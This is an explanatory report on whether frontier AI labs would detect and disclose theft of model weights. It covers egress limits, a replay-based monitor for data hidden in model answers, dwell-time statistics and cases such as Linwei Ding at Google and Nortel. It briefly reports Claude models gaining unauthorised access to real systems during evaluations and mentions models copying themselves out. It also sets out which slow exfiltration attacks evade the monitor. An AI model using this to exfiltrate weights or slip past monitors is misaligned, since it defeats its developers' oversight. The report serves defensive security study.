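# Would AI labs detect and disclose a theft of their model weights?

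## What a theft of model weights is, and what is publicly known of any

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The developer starts with a network of simple calculations whose weights are random, runs a vast quantity of text and other data through it, and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the network's output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND on how to protect them, treats a model's core capabilities as residing in its weights. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and fairly standard software can run the model, while people without the weights have to send questions to a company that has them.

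The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers, or labs. Some labs publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal these "open-weight" models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models' outputs.

A theft of weights is a case of exfiltration, the security trade's word for moving data out of the systems where its owner keeps it, without permission. The quantity of data is large but hardly forbidding. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at probably several terabytes and called its exfiltration "non-trivial but possible". (Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University centre on technology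 and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.)

A lab also cannot keep its weights in a single secure location, because it has to load them onto chips in many places to answer customers. Each of those sites then holds weights worth copying. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in chip memory, describes models running on rented hardware and in shared data centres, with the same weights used unchanged across millions of requests.

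### Why a copy is lasting, and what it is worth

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so the lab's service keeps running and customers notice nothing. If the lab does find out, it has few remedies. It can change a stolen password, but it cannot disable stolen weights, because the copy runs on the thief's machines without contacting the lab. Later safety fixes do not reach the copy either. Police might seize a server that holds it, but nobody could then prove that no other copy exists.

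The thief gets a finished model. According to Toner, this spares the thief from assembling a world-class team, doing months of research, and spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The thief can also modify the model or build on it. *CloakLM* argues that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost, which would eliminate the owner's advantage.

A thief would probably struggle to compete with the developer by selling access to a stolen model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post labelled as hastily written, that serving millions of users takes a great many chips, and that even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI's prices. The developer might also recognise a model that was sold openly. Banerjee sees more value in private use, such as removing the safeguards through training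 and using the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief could also sell the weights to another government, although Banerjee doubts they would fetch much if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is a model that the lab uses internally but has not yet released, especially one that speeds up AI research.

The argument about chips is persuasive. It implies that the thieves who would gain most from a stolen model have the least reason to show it to anyone, which makes stolen models less likely to turn up.

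The harm to the public from a theft depends partly on where the model's safeguards are. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. It also warns that theft by a rival power could erase years of technological advantage. Banerjee's post gives a reason to discount that warning a little, since weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else about how its makers built it. The thief would match the victim on the day of the theft but would also need the victim's methods to keep up.

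### Four things called "model theft"

Those methods are a separate target, and in some ways easier to steal. Algorithmic secrets are a lab's unpublished techniques and know-how, including a model's design, the sequence of steps in its training, and research ideas that nobody outside the lab has tried. Toner observes that such a secret is often only a few sentences, perhaps just one, in an internal document or chat channel. Researchers also take these secrets with them when they change employers. Monitoring a lab's network for terabytes of outgoing data would not detect any of these losses.

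Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, without taking the weights file or a lab's notes. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over outsiders who distill a competitor's model. Early in 2026 the big American labs accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and politicians began calling it theft; one bill in Congress is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to the word because distillers don't break in or download weights. They get only the kind of output any account holder could get, which is hard to claim as a trade secret. Sokhansanj argues that distillers most clearly break the law when they use fake accounts and other tricks to get around a lab's access controls.

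Toner agrees that distillation cannot steal a whole model and only lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. The difference also matters for detection, because a distiller's questions all pass through the lab's own service. The lab therefore has a record of them, though it may take time to see what thousands of accounts have in common. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model without the lab's service, so the lab gets no such record.

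The remaining case is a leak, in which weights get out by mistake or a person with legitimate access passes them on. Two leaks are well known. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the models kept circulating. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models made by the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model.

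The leakers published the weights, and people online noticed, so neither company had to search for an intruder. These episodes therefore provide very little evidence about whether a lab would notice a theft that the thief kept secret, though they do confirm that leaked weights cannot be recovered.

### Who might do it

A state's intelligence service has the patience and skill for a long operation and, as Banerjee points out, a diplomatic reason to keep it secret. Criminals want money, which they might get by selling the file, extorting its owner, or reselling the owner's computing power instead. A rival company would have to hide the source of its sudden improvement from customers and courts. Insiders already have access, and may be acting for any of these parties or because they believe the model ought to be free. Some rules also cover a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems.

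### What can happen after a theft

A theft can end in four ways for the lab. The lab may never notice. It may notice and keep quiet. It may make a confidential report, which goes only to a government body that does not publish it. Or the theft may become public because the lab, a journalist, a prosecutor or the thief reveals it.

The first three outcomes look the same to an ordinary reader of the news, but the difference matters to governments and other labs. A government that has a confidential report can warn other labs, look for the thief and prepare for misuse of the model, which it can't do if the lab told no one.

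"Disclosure" needs a stated audience, because a company can tell some parties about a theft and not others. Inside the company, the security team might tell senior management, the board or the whole staff. The company might also tell the police, regulators, investors, business customers, other labs facing the same attacker, or the public. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. According to The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI.

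The detection lag is the time from the start of the intrusion or theft until the victim knows of it. Security firms measure a version of this called "dwell time". The lag can be weeks longer if it is counted from the intrusion, since an intruder may be in a network that long before copying anything. The disclosure lag is the time from when the victim learns of the theft until it tells someone outside the company. In the OpenAI case, the meeting with staff did not end the disclosure lag.

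The two lags have different causes and need different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the time between a theft and its discovery, but it won't make a company disclose a theft it has decided to keep quiet. A legal reporting deadline can shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure. Because the deadline usually runs from discovery, a lab that doesn't look for thefts may never have to report one. The two lags can also be hard to separate in practice, because a company tends to learn of a breach in stages. It might notice an odd login one day and find evidence of copying some weeks later.

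### The public record

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole its weights. Thefts could still have happened without being confirmed or made public. The statement also holds only if leaks by people with legitimate access, as in the LLaMA and Mistral episodes, do not count as theft.

Toner's testimony of April 2026 sorts a lab's valuables into models, algorithms, data and hardware, and lists thefts that had already happened. The example for algorithms is the OpenAI break-in. The example for hardware is the case of Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. The example for data is Mercor, a supplier of training data to leading labs, which lost four terabytes to hackers in spring 2026. Toner gives no example for models. However, four terabytes is about the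 size Toner suggests for a frontier model's weights, so thieves can evidently get that much data out of a company in the AI business, though Mercor's defences may have been weaker than a lab's.

The closest thing to a confirmed weight theft happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which is not a frontier developer but runs models for more than 10,000 other businesses. On 9 November it told customers that a breach in early October had "impacted" what it called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports more specifically, in *警惕AI資安風險*, that there was unauthorised access to incomplete model weights.

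This falls short of a theft of frontier model weights. The affected material belonged to Fireworks' customers, the models were incomplete, and "impacted" could mean that the intruders copied the files or only accessed them. The intruders may not have been after the models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives. 林 connects the incident with "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell illicit access to language models and leave the victim with a bill that can reach $100,000 a day.

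The case is still a very good illustration of the two clocks. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October and began telling customers the next day. But according to 林, the company said in that first notice that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. It corrected this 34 days after discovering the misuse. Before the correction, on 24 October, intruders used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and take more customer data.

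Customers also learned of the intrusion in stages. Notion, a software company that uses Fireworks, gives the dates in its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which proved to be synthetic test material. On 6 November it warned that they might have accessed customer data as well, and on 8 November it confirmed which data. Notion wrote to its affected customers on 9 November. The data included their chat transcripts, and Notion advised anyone who had pasted passwords into those chats to change them.

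## Noticing the copying while it happens

Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials first. Copying itself is harder to notice, because computers read and send files all day and a theft uses the same operations.

A thief still leaves traces, because a person or program has to open the weights, copy them, and move the data out of the building or over the network. Defenders also have an advantage that they lack with customer records, because weights sit in a few very large files that hardly anyone needs to read in full.

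### Who opens the weight files

Storage systems can log every read of a file, including the account, the machine, the time and the amount of data. A defender can set an alarm for an account that has never read the weights, or for a full copy written to an unfamiliar location. RAND's 2024 report advised labs to keep all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems and give fewer people access. Both steps make the log easier to review because it contains fewer legitimate events.

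Labs still have many legitimate reasons to read or copy their weights. A server loads them whenever it starts, a training run saves new copies as it goes, and researchers copy models to test them. Suppose a lab has 10,000 legitimate reads a day and an alarm that wrongly flags one in a thousand. Its security staff would investigate ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, while looking for a theft that may never happen. After dismissing thousands of false alarms, they are likely to dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

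This kind of monitoring works worst against a thief who has taken over an account or machine that is supposed to read the weights, because the log then looks normal. It also fails if the thief copies the weights from the memory of a running server, where they are already in usable form, since nobody has to open the file again. Some labs require a second person to approve each access, which helps against a stolen password or a lone insider but does little about servers that load weights automatically.

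### What code runs on the machines

A machine that answers customers' questions should run the same few programs every day. The defender can list the approved programs and block or flag everything else, a practice called allowlisting. In remote attestation, a further safeguard, a chip in the machine signs a record of the software that the machine started with. A separate computer checks this record and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the software has not been altered.

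False alarms come mostly from the lab's own engineers, who update the serving software often and bring in unlisted tools when something breaks. The problem is much worse on research machines, where staff write and run new code all day. A strict list would raise alarms constantly there, and a loose one would let almost anything through. Those machines also hold the unreleased models that Banerjee considers the most valuable target.

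Allowlisting also misses malicious code inside an approved program, such as code that arrives in a supplier's update. A lab that rents its hardware depends on the cloud company to notice tampering below the level the lab can see. The second group of intruders at Fireworks got in through a breach at an outside cloud provider.

### How much data leaves

The size of the weights matters most where data leaves the network. A trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time in which anyone could send the model out.

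| Speed of the connection | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | under 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | about 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | about 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | about 18.5 days |

Compression shortens the time needed, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, demonstrated.

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. The cap can be low for a service that sends only text. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so a million users need an average of less than 3 megabits per second in total. Real traffic has peaks and overhead, but it would not need a gigabit per second. Images, speech and video take far more data, so a lab that sells those needs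 a higher cap. The cap also has to cover the whole site, because a hundred machines capped at 10 megabits per second each can together send a gigabit per second.

The cap makes a theft take longer, but that helps only if somebody is watching for it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, *p*, of noticing the intruder each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5%, for example, a thief who needs 4.4 hours succeeds 99% of the time, and one who needs 18.5 days succeeds 39% of the time. If *p* rises to 20%, the slower theft succeeds less than 2% of the time.

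The model probably overstates the defender's chances, because it treats each day as an independent chance to detect the theft. A lab that misses a transfer on Monday because no sensor covers that connection will miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. If the chance of such a blind spot is one in three, the thief's chance of success is at least one in three, even if a cap stretches the theft over a year.

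A volume alarm goes off when a machine sends much more data than usual, or sends data to an address it has never contacted. Labs set off many of these alarms themselves, because they have to send each new version of a model to every data centre that will serve it, and these transfers look much like a theft on a traffic graph. The security team therefore needs to know which transfers colleagues have planned. Traffic monitoring does not detect a thief who carries the weights out on a drive.

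A cap on outbound bandwidth does little to stop a thief who wants algorithmic secrets. The text of a hundred-page research document takes up about 300 kilobytes, which can be sent in a quarter of a second under a cap of 10 megabits per second. A cap low enough to stop such documents would also stop staff from sending email, so a lab could have excellent egress controls and still have everything it knows about training its next model stolen.

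### Data hidden in a model's answers

A server that holds the weights must send answers to customers, so a lab can't block all of its outbound traffic. A thief who controls the server could hide data in the wording of those answers. Limiting how much data can leave the server (an egress limit) slows this down, but the answers still look like ordinary traffic.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests a way to catch the copying. (Keri Warr works at Anthropic.) A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the lab fixes the seed in advance, it can replay the same prompt on a machine it trusts and see which tokens the server should have returned. A different token, called a mismatch, may be a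 sign of tampering.

Honest servers produce mismatches too. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and when two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks. Across the four models tested, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm that went off at any mismatch would be useless. But rounding is unlikely to explain a mismatch when the correct token had a clear lead. The monitor therefore compares the size of the lead with seven thresholds and checks whether mismatches above each threshold appear in more answers than is normal for honest servers. The researchers used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate the normal rates.

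Checking after every answer makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and someone runs it on a hundred separate batches of honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. A monitor that runs for months would almost certainly raise some.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues get round this with a method that resembles a gambler's account. The account opens with a balance of 1. Before each answer the monitor fixes a stake, λ, on the answer containing a suspicious mismatch. Afterwards it multiplies the balance by

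1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the mismatch appeared and 0 if it did not, and *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. Say *q* is 10%, in which case the largest stake the method allows is 5. A mismatch then multiplies the balance by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest answers contain the mismatch 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is exactly 1. The balance has no tendency to grow on honest traffic. On a server that keeps producing extra mismatches, it does.

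The monitor keeps one such account for each threshold and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. A balance that does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever getting that high, by a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939. The researchers add another half a percent for the risk that they estimated *q* too low. The chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is therefore at most 1%, however often the lab checks the balance.

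They then simulated two attackers, one weaker and one stronger, on four openly available models. Only the stronger attacker knew the seed. For each setting, they resampled recorded answers to build 1,000 streams of 250 answers each.

| Model | Design | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: streams caught within 250 answers, at the lowest, middle and highest leak rates |
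|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | dense | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | mixture of experts | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised an alarm on an honest one. If the attacker's answers were about as long as the honest ones, a few hundred tokens each, the alarm went off after the attacker had sent out roughly a hundred bytes or less of a file that might hold two trillion.

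In the same test, an earlier rule that flags individual tokens missed the weaker attacker every time and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The comparison is a little harsh, because the rule didn't specify how to combine its flags over time, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to sound the alarm at the first dangerous token. Still, the result shows how easily a sensible-looking detector can raise so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore it.

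Against the stronger attacker, the results depended on the model. A "dense" model uses its whole network on every token, while a "mixture of experts" uses only some parts. The two mixture models produced more mismatches when there was no attack, including more that rounding could not easily explain, and this made the attack harder to distinguish. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that the design itself was the cause. But many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, so a lab could not assume that the better results from the dense models would hold for its own. The largest model tested has 32 billion weights, far fewer than the trillion assumed above.

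The attacks that escaped detection were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, sending 2 terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, or well over a trillion answers of the length used in the experiment. A 200-character note would take only a couple of hundred answers. So even when the monitor raises no alarm, it makes bulk theft through answers very unattractive, but it does much less to protect a password or a research idea.

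The false-alarm guarantee also holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay similar to those used for calibration. A lab that changes any of them may have to calibrate again, and labs now release new models every few weeks. Replaying answers uses computing power, so a lab might check only a sample of its traffic, which would delay the alarm.

### What staff do

An employee who means to take something may download documents in bulk, open projects unrelated to their job, plug in a storage device or send files to a personal account. Companies watch for these signs most closely in the weeks before someone leaves.

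Innocent people do most of these things too. Researchers read outside their own projects to get ideas. They change teams, work odd hours and copy large files before a deadline. A lab that investigates all of this will annoy people its competitors would gladly hire, so it has a reason to set a high threshold for alerts.

Even a sensitive alarm works poorly against someone who steals material they use in their ordinary work. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google employee when he took the company's files. No monitoring system can detect what a departing researcher will tell a new employer. A lab can at most divide up its secrets so that each person knows fewer of them, which also slows down the research.

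Labs now have to watch their AI systems in much the same way, because an AI agent that writes code inside a company may hold credentials and run programs as an employee does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of its own models. The appendix lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions, along with isolated test environments and reviews of proposed code changes.

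### What the labs say about their own defences

A 2024 RAND report listed 38 ways to attack a lab's weights and gave the industry a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker that the lab should be able to stop | Rough budget of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
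| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND thought the fifth level would take years of further work and help from national security agencies. The levels describe a lab's defences as a whole and don't include a figure for how quickly the lab would notice a theft. A lab could also aim for a level without anyone outside confirming that it had reached it.

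Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out its precautions for dangerous capabilities, recommends RAND security levels for protecting weights, with higher levels for more capable models. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists security controls that include continuous monitoring of security logs by on-call staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also blocked its internal systems from connecting to the internet without explicit approval, which should make an unexpected connection stand out.

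Meta promised less in its 2025 framework. For its most dangerous models, it would restrict access to a small number of experts and protect against exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, so theft was a smaller worry. xAI said in 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, a claim that does not cover foreign intelligence services.

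These companies revise their frameworks, and current practice may be stricter. The 2025 versions describe the precautions a lab intends to take. They don't include results from a test in which an authorized team tried to copy the weights and the lab measured how long it took to notice, which would be far better evidence.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) goes into more detail about exfiltration. It describes the security standard the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent the theft of weights. The measures included two-person approval for access to weights, allowlisting, and limits on the bandwidth out of the systems where weights are stored. The bandwidth limits are based on the arithmetic above. Anthropic called the controls unfinished and said it would keep improving its egress controls and defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".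 It sensibly did not publish the size of the bandwidth cap, so nobody outside the company can work out how many days a thief would need.

Anthropic's August 2026 report is more candid about security than companies usually are. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) found some of its information alarming and noted that Anthropic did not have to disclose it. He was moderately reassured, assuming the company had not left out the worst. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic reported an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that flag misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. Defenders need to test their alarms with staged thefts, because a broken detector is as silent as a working one in a year without thefts.

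Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. An outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic later searched 481 million model transcripts and examined 9.2 million more closely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even so, it did not find one incident from January until August.

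Nobody stole weights in these incidents, and the open connection was in a partner's test environment, so they are only indirect evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. But they show that a lab with unusually good records can wrongly believe a system is cut off from the internet and take months to discover the mistake. Ten hours is also long enough to transfer 2 terabytes twice at a gigabit per second. Anthropic says it has since introduced more thorough monitoring and set requirements for partners who test its unreleased models.

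### Anthropic's delayed training

Anthropic has also held back a model because it was not satisfied with its protection against theft. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, the company said it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) attributes the delay to stronger safeguards against weight theft. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

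Five weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may or may not be the delay described above. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) says the aim was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", where alignment means how reliably the model behaves as intended. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report that other outlets carried on 1 December, is also about the move to January.

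Both delays lasted more than a month and involved protecting weights. But the prospectus described its delay in the past tense, before the planned November start, and gave only protection of the company's technology as the reason, not work on alignment. That seems more like an earlier delay, though it would also fit a decision in October to postpone the November run. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic gave neither the date of the delay in the prospectus nor the name of the model, and press coverage of the essay does not connect the two delays. It is unclear whether Anthropic has delayed training once or twice for this reason.

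Either way, the delay is better evidence than a framework document, because the company had to give something up. Anthropic evidently judged that its defences were not good enough for the model it was about to train. Postponing the run also protects that model completely until training starts, because there are no weights to steal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company has tightened its internal security and is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic has not said how many of them will work on detecting theft.

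Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to a security incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He can rule out only the incidents that Anthropic's monitoring would have detected.

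## How long thefts have gone unnoticed

Amodei's assurance depends on how quickly monitoring finds intruders, and the best figures on that come from outside the AI industry. Mandiant is a Google-owned security company that organisations call in after a break-in. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that the firm investigated in 2025, so about half of these victims took longer than two weeks to learn of the intruder.

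The figure fell from 416 days in 2011 to 56 in 2019 and 24 in 2020, according to earlier editions of *M-Trends*. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the report, gives 146 days for 2015. The figure reached a low of 10 days in 2023 and has risen in both years since. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who typically use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies.

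In 2025, the victim's own staff found the first evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party, such as the police or another company, told the victim in 34% of the 2025 cases, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%.

Discovery also took longer when victims heard about the intrusion from an outside party than when they found it themselves. Longform's summary of the same report gives a separate median for each group.

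| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Time before the victim knew |
|---|---|
| All cases | median 14 days |
| Victim's own staff found it | median 9 days |
| An outside party told the victim | median 25 days |
| Espionage | median 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers | median 122 days |
| Cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor | average 393 days |

### Why 14 days is too optimistic

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to make themselves known. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Such cases lower the median time to detection, and the effect used to be large. In 2020, when ransomware made up a quarter of Mandiant's investigations, the median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else.

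The distortion is probably smaller now, because Longform puts ransomware at 13% of the 2025 investigations. Victims heard from the attackers in 14% of those investigations. If attackers announced themselves in 44% of the ransomware cases, those cases account for about 6 of the 14 percentage points. Much of the rest presumably comes from thieves who copied data and demanded money not to publish it. A lab would hear just as promptly from anyone who stole its weights to extort it, but it would not hear from an intelligence service.

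For a lab worried about foreign states, the 122-day median for espionage is a better guide, though some intrusions last far longer. Those using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder come back at will, lasted 393 days on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that intruders install BRICKSTORM on network appliances that cannot run ordinary security software, and that it often survives both a restart and a standard clean-up. The 393-day figure is not strictly comparable with the medians, because a few very long cases can push up an average.

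Even these figures may be too low, because many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days. A company that discovers a 393-day-old intrusion would have no logs from the first 303 days, so investigators would have to date the break-in from other surviving traces. The earliest of these may date from after the break-in but not before it, so any error makes the dwell time look shorter.

The statistics also leave out intrusions that nobody has found, and nobody knows what share of all intrusions those are. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies and 60 of the companies eventually notice. The published median would be about the 30th-fastest discovery, but the median for all 100 would be about the 50th, which is among the slowest of the 60. If fewer than half of the companies ever noticed, the typical victim would never find out.

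Mandiant's cases also leave out some of the fastest discoveries, which biases the data in the other direction. A company with a strong security team may catch an intruder within hours and have no reason to hire Mandiant. Frontier developers ought to have strong teams, but state hackers choose their methods to suit a well-defended target, so it would be rash for a lab to assume that it will detect an intrusion much faster than the median for espionage cases.

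### Six thefts of technical secrets

The cases below show how individual victims found out about thefts. These companies lost designs, code or research, so they are more like an AI lab than a shop that lost its customers' card numbers.

| Victim | Stolen material | Start | How the victim found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Linwei Ding) | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | May 2022 | December 2023: learned of his start-up, then searched his past activity | Criminal charges, March 2024 |
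| Nortel | Research reports, technical papers, business plans, email | 2000 or earlier | 2004: an employee noticed odd downloads | Newspaper report, February 2012 |
| American Superconductor | Source code for wind turbine controls | March 2011 | June 2011: technicians found stolen software in a turbine | Company announcement, September 2011 |
| Technology and manufacturing companies ("CuckooBees") | Blueprints, formulas and manufacturing data | 2019 or earlier | 2021: outside investigators | Security firm's report, May 2022 |
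| NXP | Chip designs and email, extent unclear | Late 2017 | January 2020: traces in another company's break-in | Newspaper report, November 2023 |
| ASML | Data about chipmaking technology | Not public | Not public | Company's annual report, February 2023 |

The six cases are not a representative sample, because each became public only when a prosecutor, a journalist, a security firm or the victim chose to talk about it. The table is useful for showing how companies discovered thefts, but its average lag would be a poor estimate of how long thefts usually go unnoticed.

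### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding was a software engineer who worked on Google's data centres, so he had permission to read much of what he took. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. He uploaded more than 500 files this way between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

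At the time, Google logged certain transfers out of its network and compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges. Ding spent about five months of this period in China. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported, citing the indictment, that another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it seem he was there.

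Google detected one of Ding's uploads before it knew about the earlier ones. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and a Google investigator questioned him about it within six days. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and did not mention the earlier 500 files.

Three weeks later, on 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. He had resigned three days earlier and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the older uploads, 587 days after the first and about eight months after the last.

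Google had the evidence in its logs and a reason to look at this employee, but it still took his word for three weeks. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates his download of the stolen files to his own computer to less than two weeks before he resigned. By that account, he downloaded them after signing the statement. If Google had searched his older activity on 8 December, it might have prevented the download.

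The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight, so Google took about a week at most to report the theft. The public learned of the case in March, when prosecutors announced the charges.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. On 20 August the trial judge overturned part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He acquitted Ding on the seven counts of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the seven counts of trade-secret theft. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing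 AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The trial also showed why no one was suspicious when Ding read the documents. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and that some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury rejected the lawyers' argument that the documents were not really secret. But when that many people are allowed to read a file, a log of who opened it hardly helps a security team detect theft.

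### Nortel

In 2000, Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, was one of the world's most valuable companies. Intruders already had access to its network, using passwords belonging to seven of its executives. This account comes mostly from Brian Shields, who led the company's investigation and spoke to The Wall Street Journal in 2012. *Cyber-Spies Intercepted Sensitive Files, Emails From Nortel* (Rashid, 2012) summarises what he told the newspaper.

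In 2004 a Nortel employee noticed that a senior executive appeared to have downloaded an unusual set of documents, but the executive denied it. Investigators traced the activity to internet addresses in China. The intruders had been copying whole folders from product development and research, according to *The Nortel Job*, Magzter's extract from a Bloomberg Businessweek article.

Nortel then failed to remove the hackers. SecurityWeek's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Had Deep Access Inside Nortel for Nearly a Decade* quotes an internal report saying that the company "did nothing from a security standpoint" beyond resetting the seven passwords. Six months later, Shields saw computers still sending data to the same Shanghai addresses. He proposed further measures, but Nortel declined them. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) reports that in 2009 investigators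 found spyware on company computers, one of which had an encrypted connection to a machine near Beijing.

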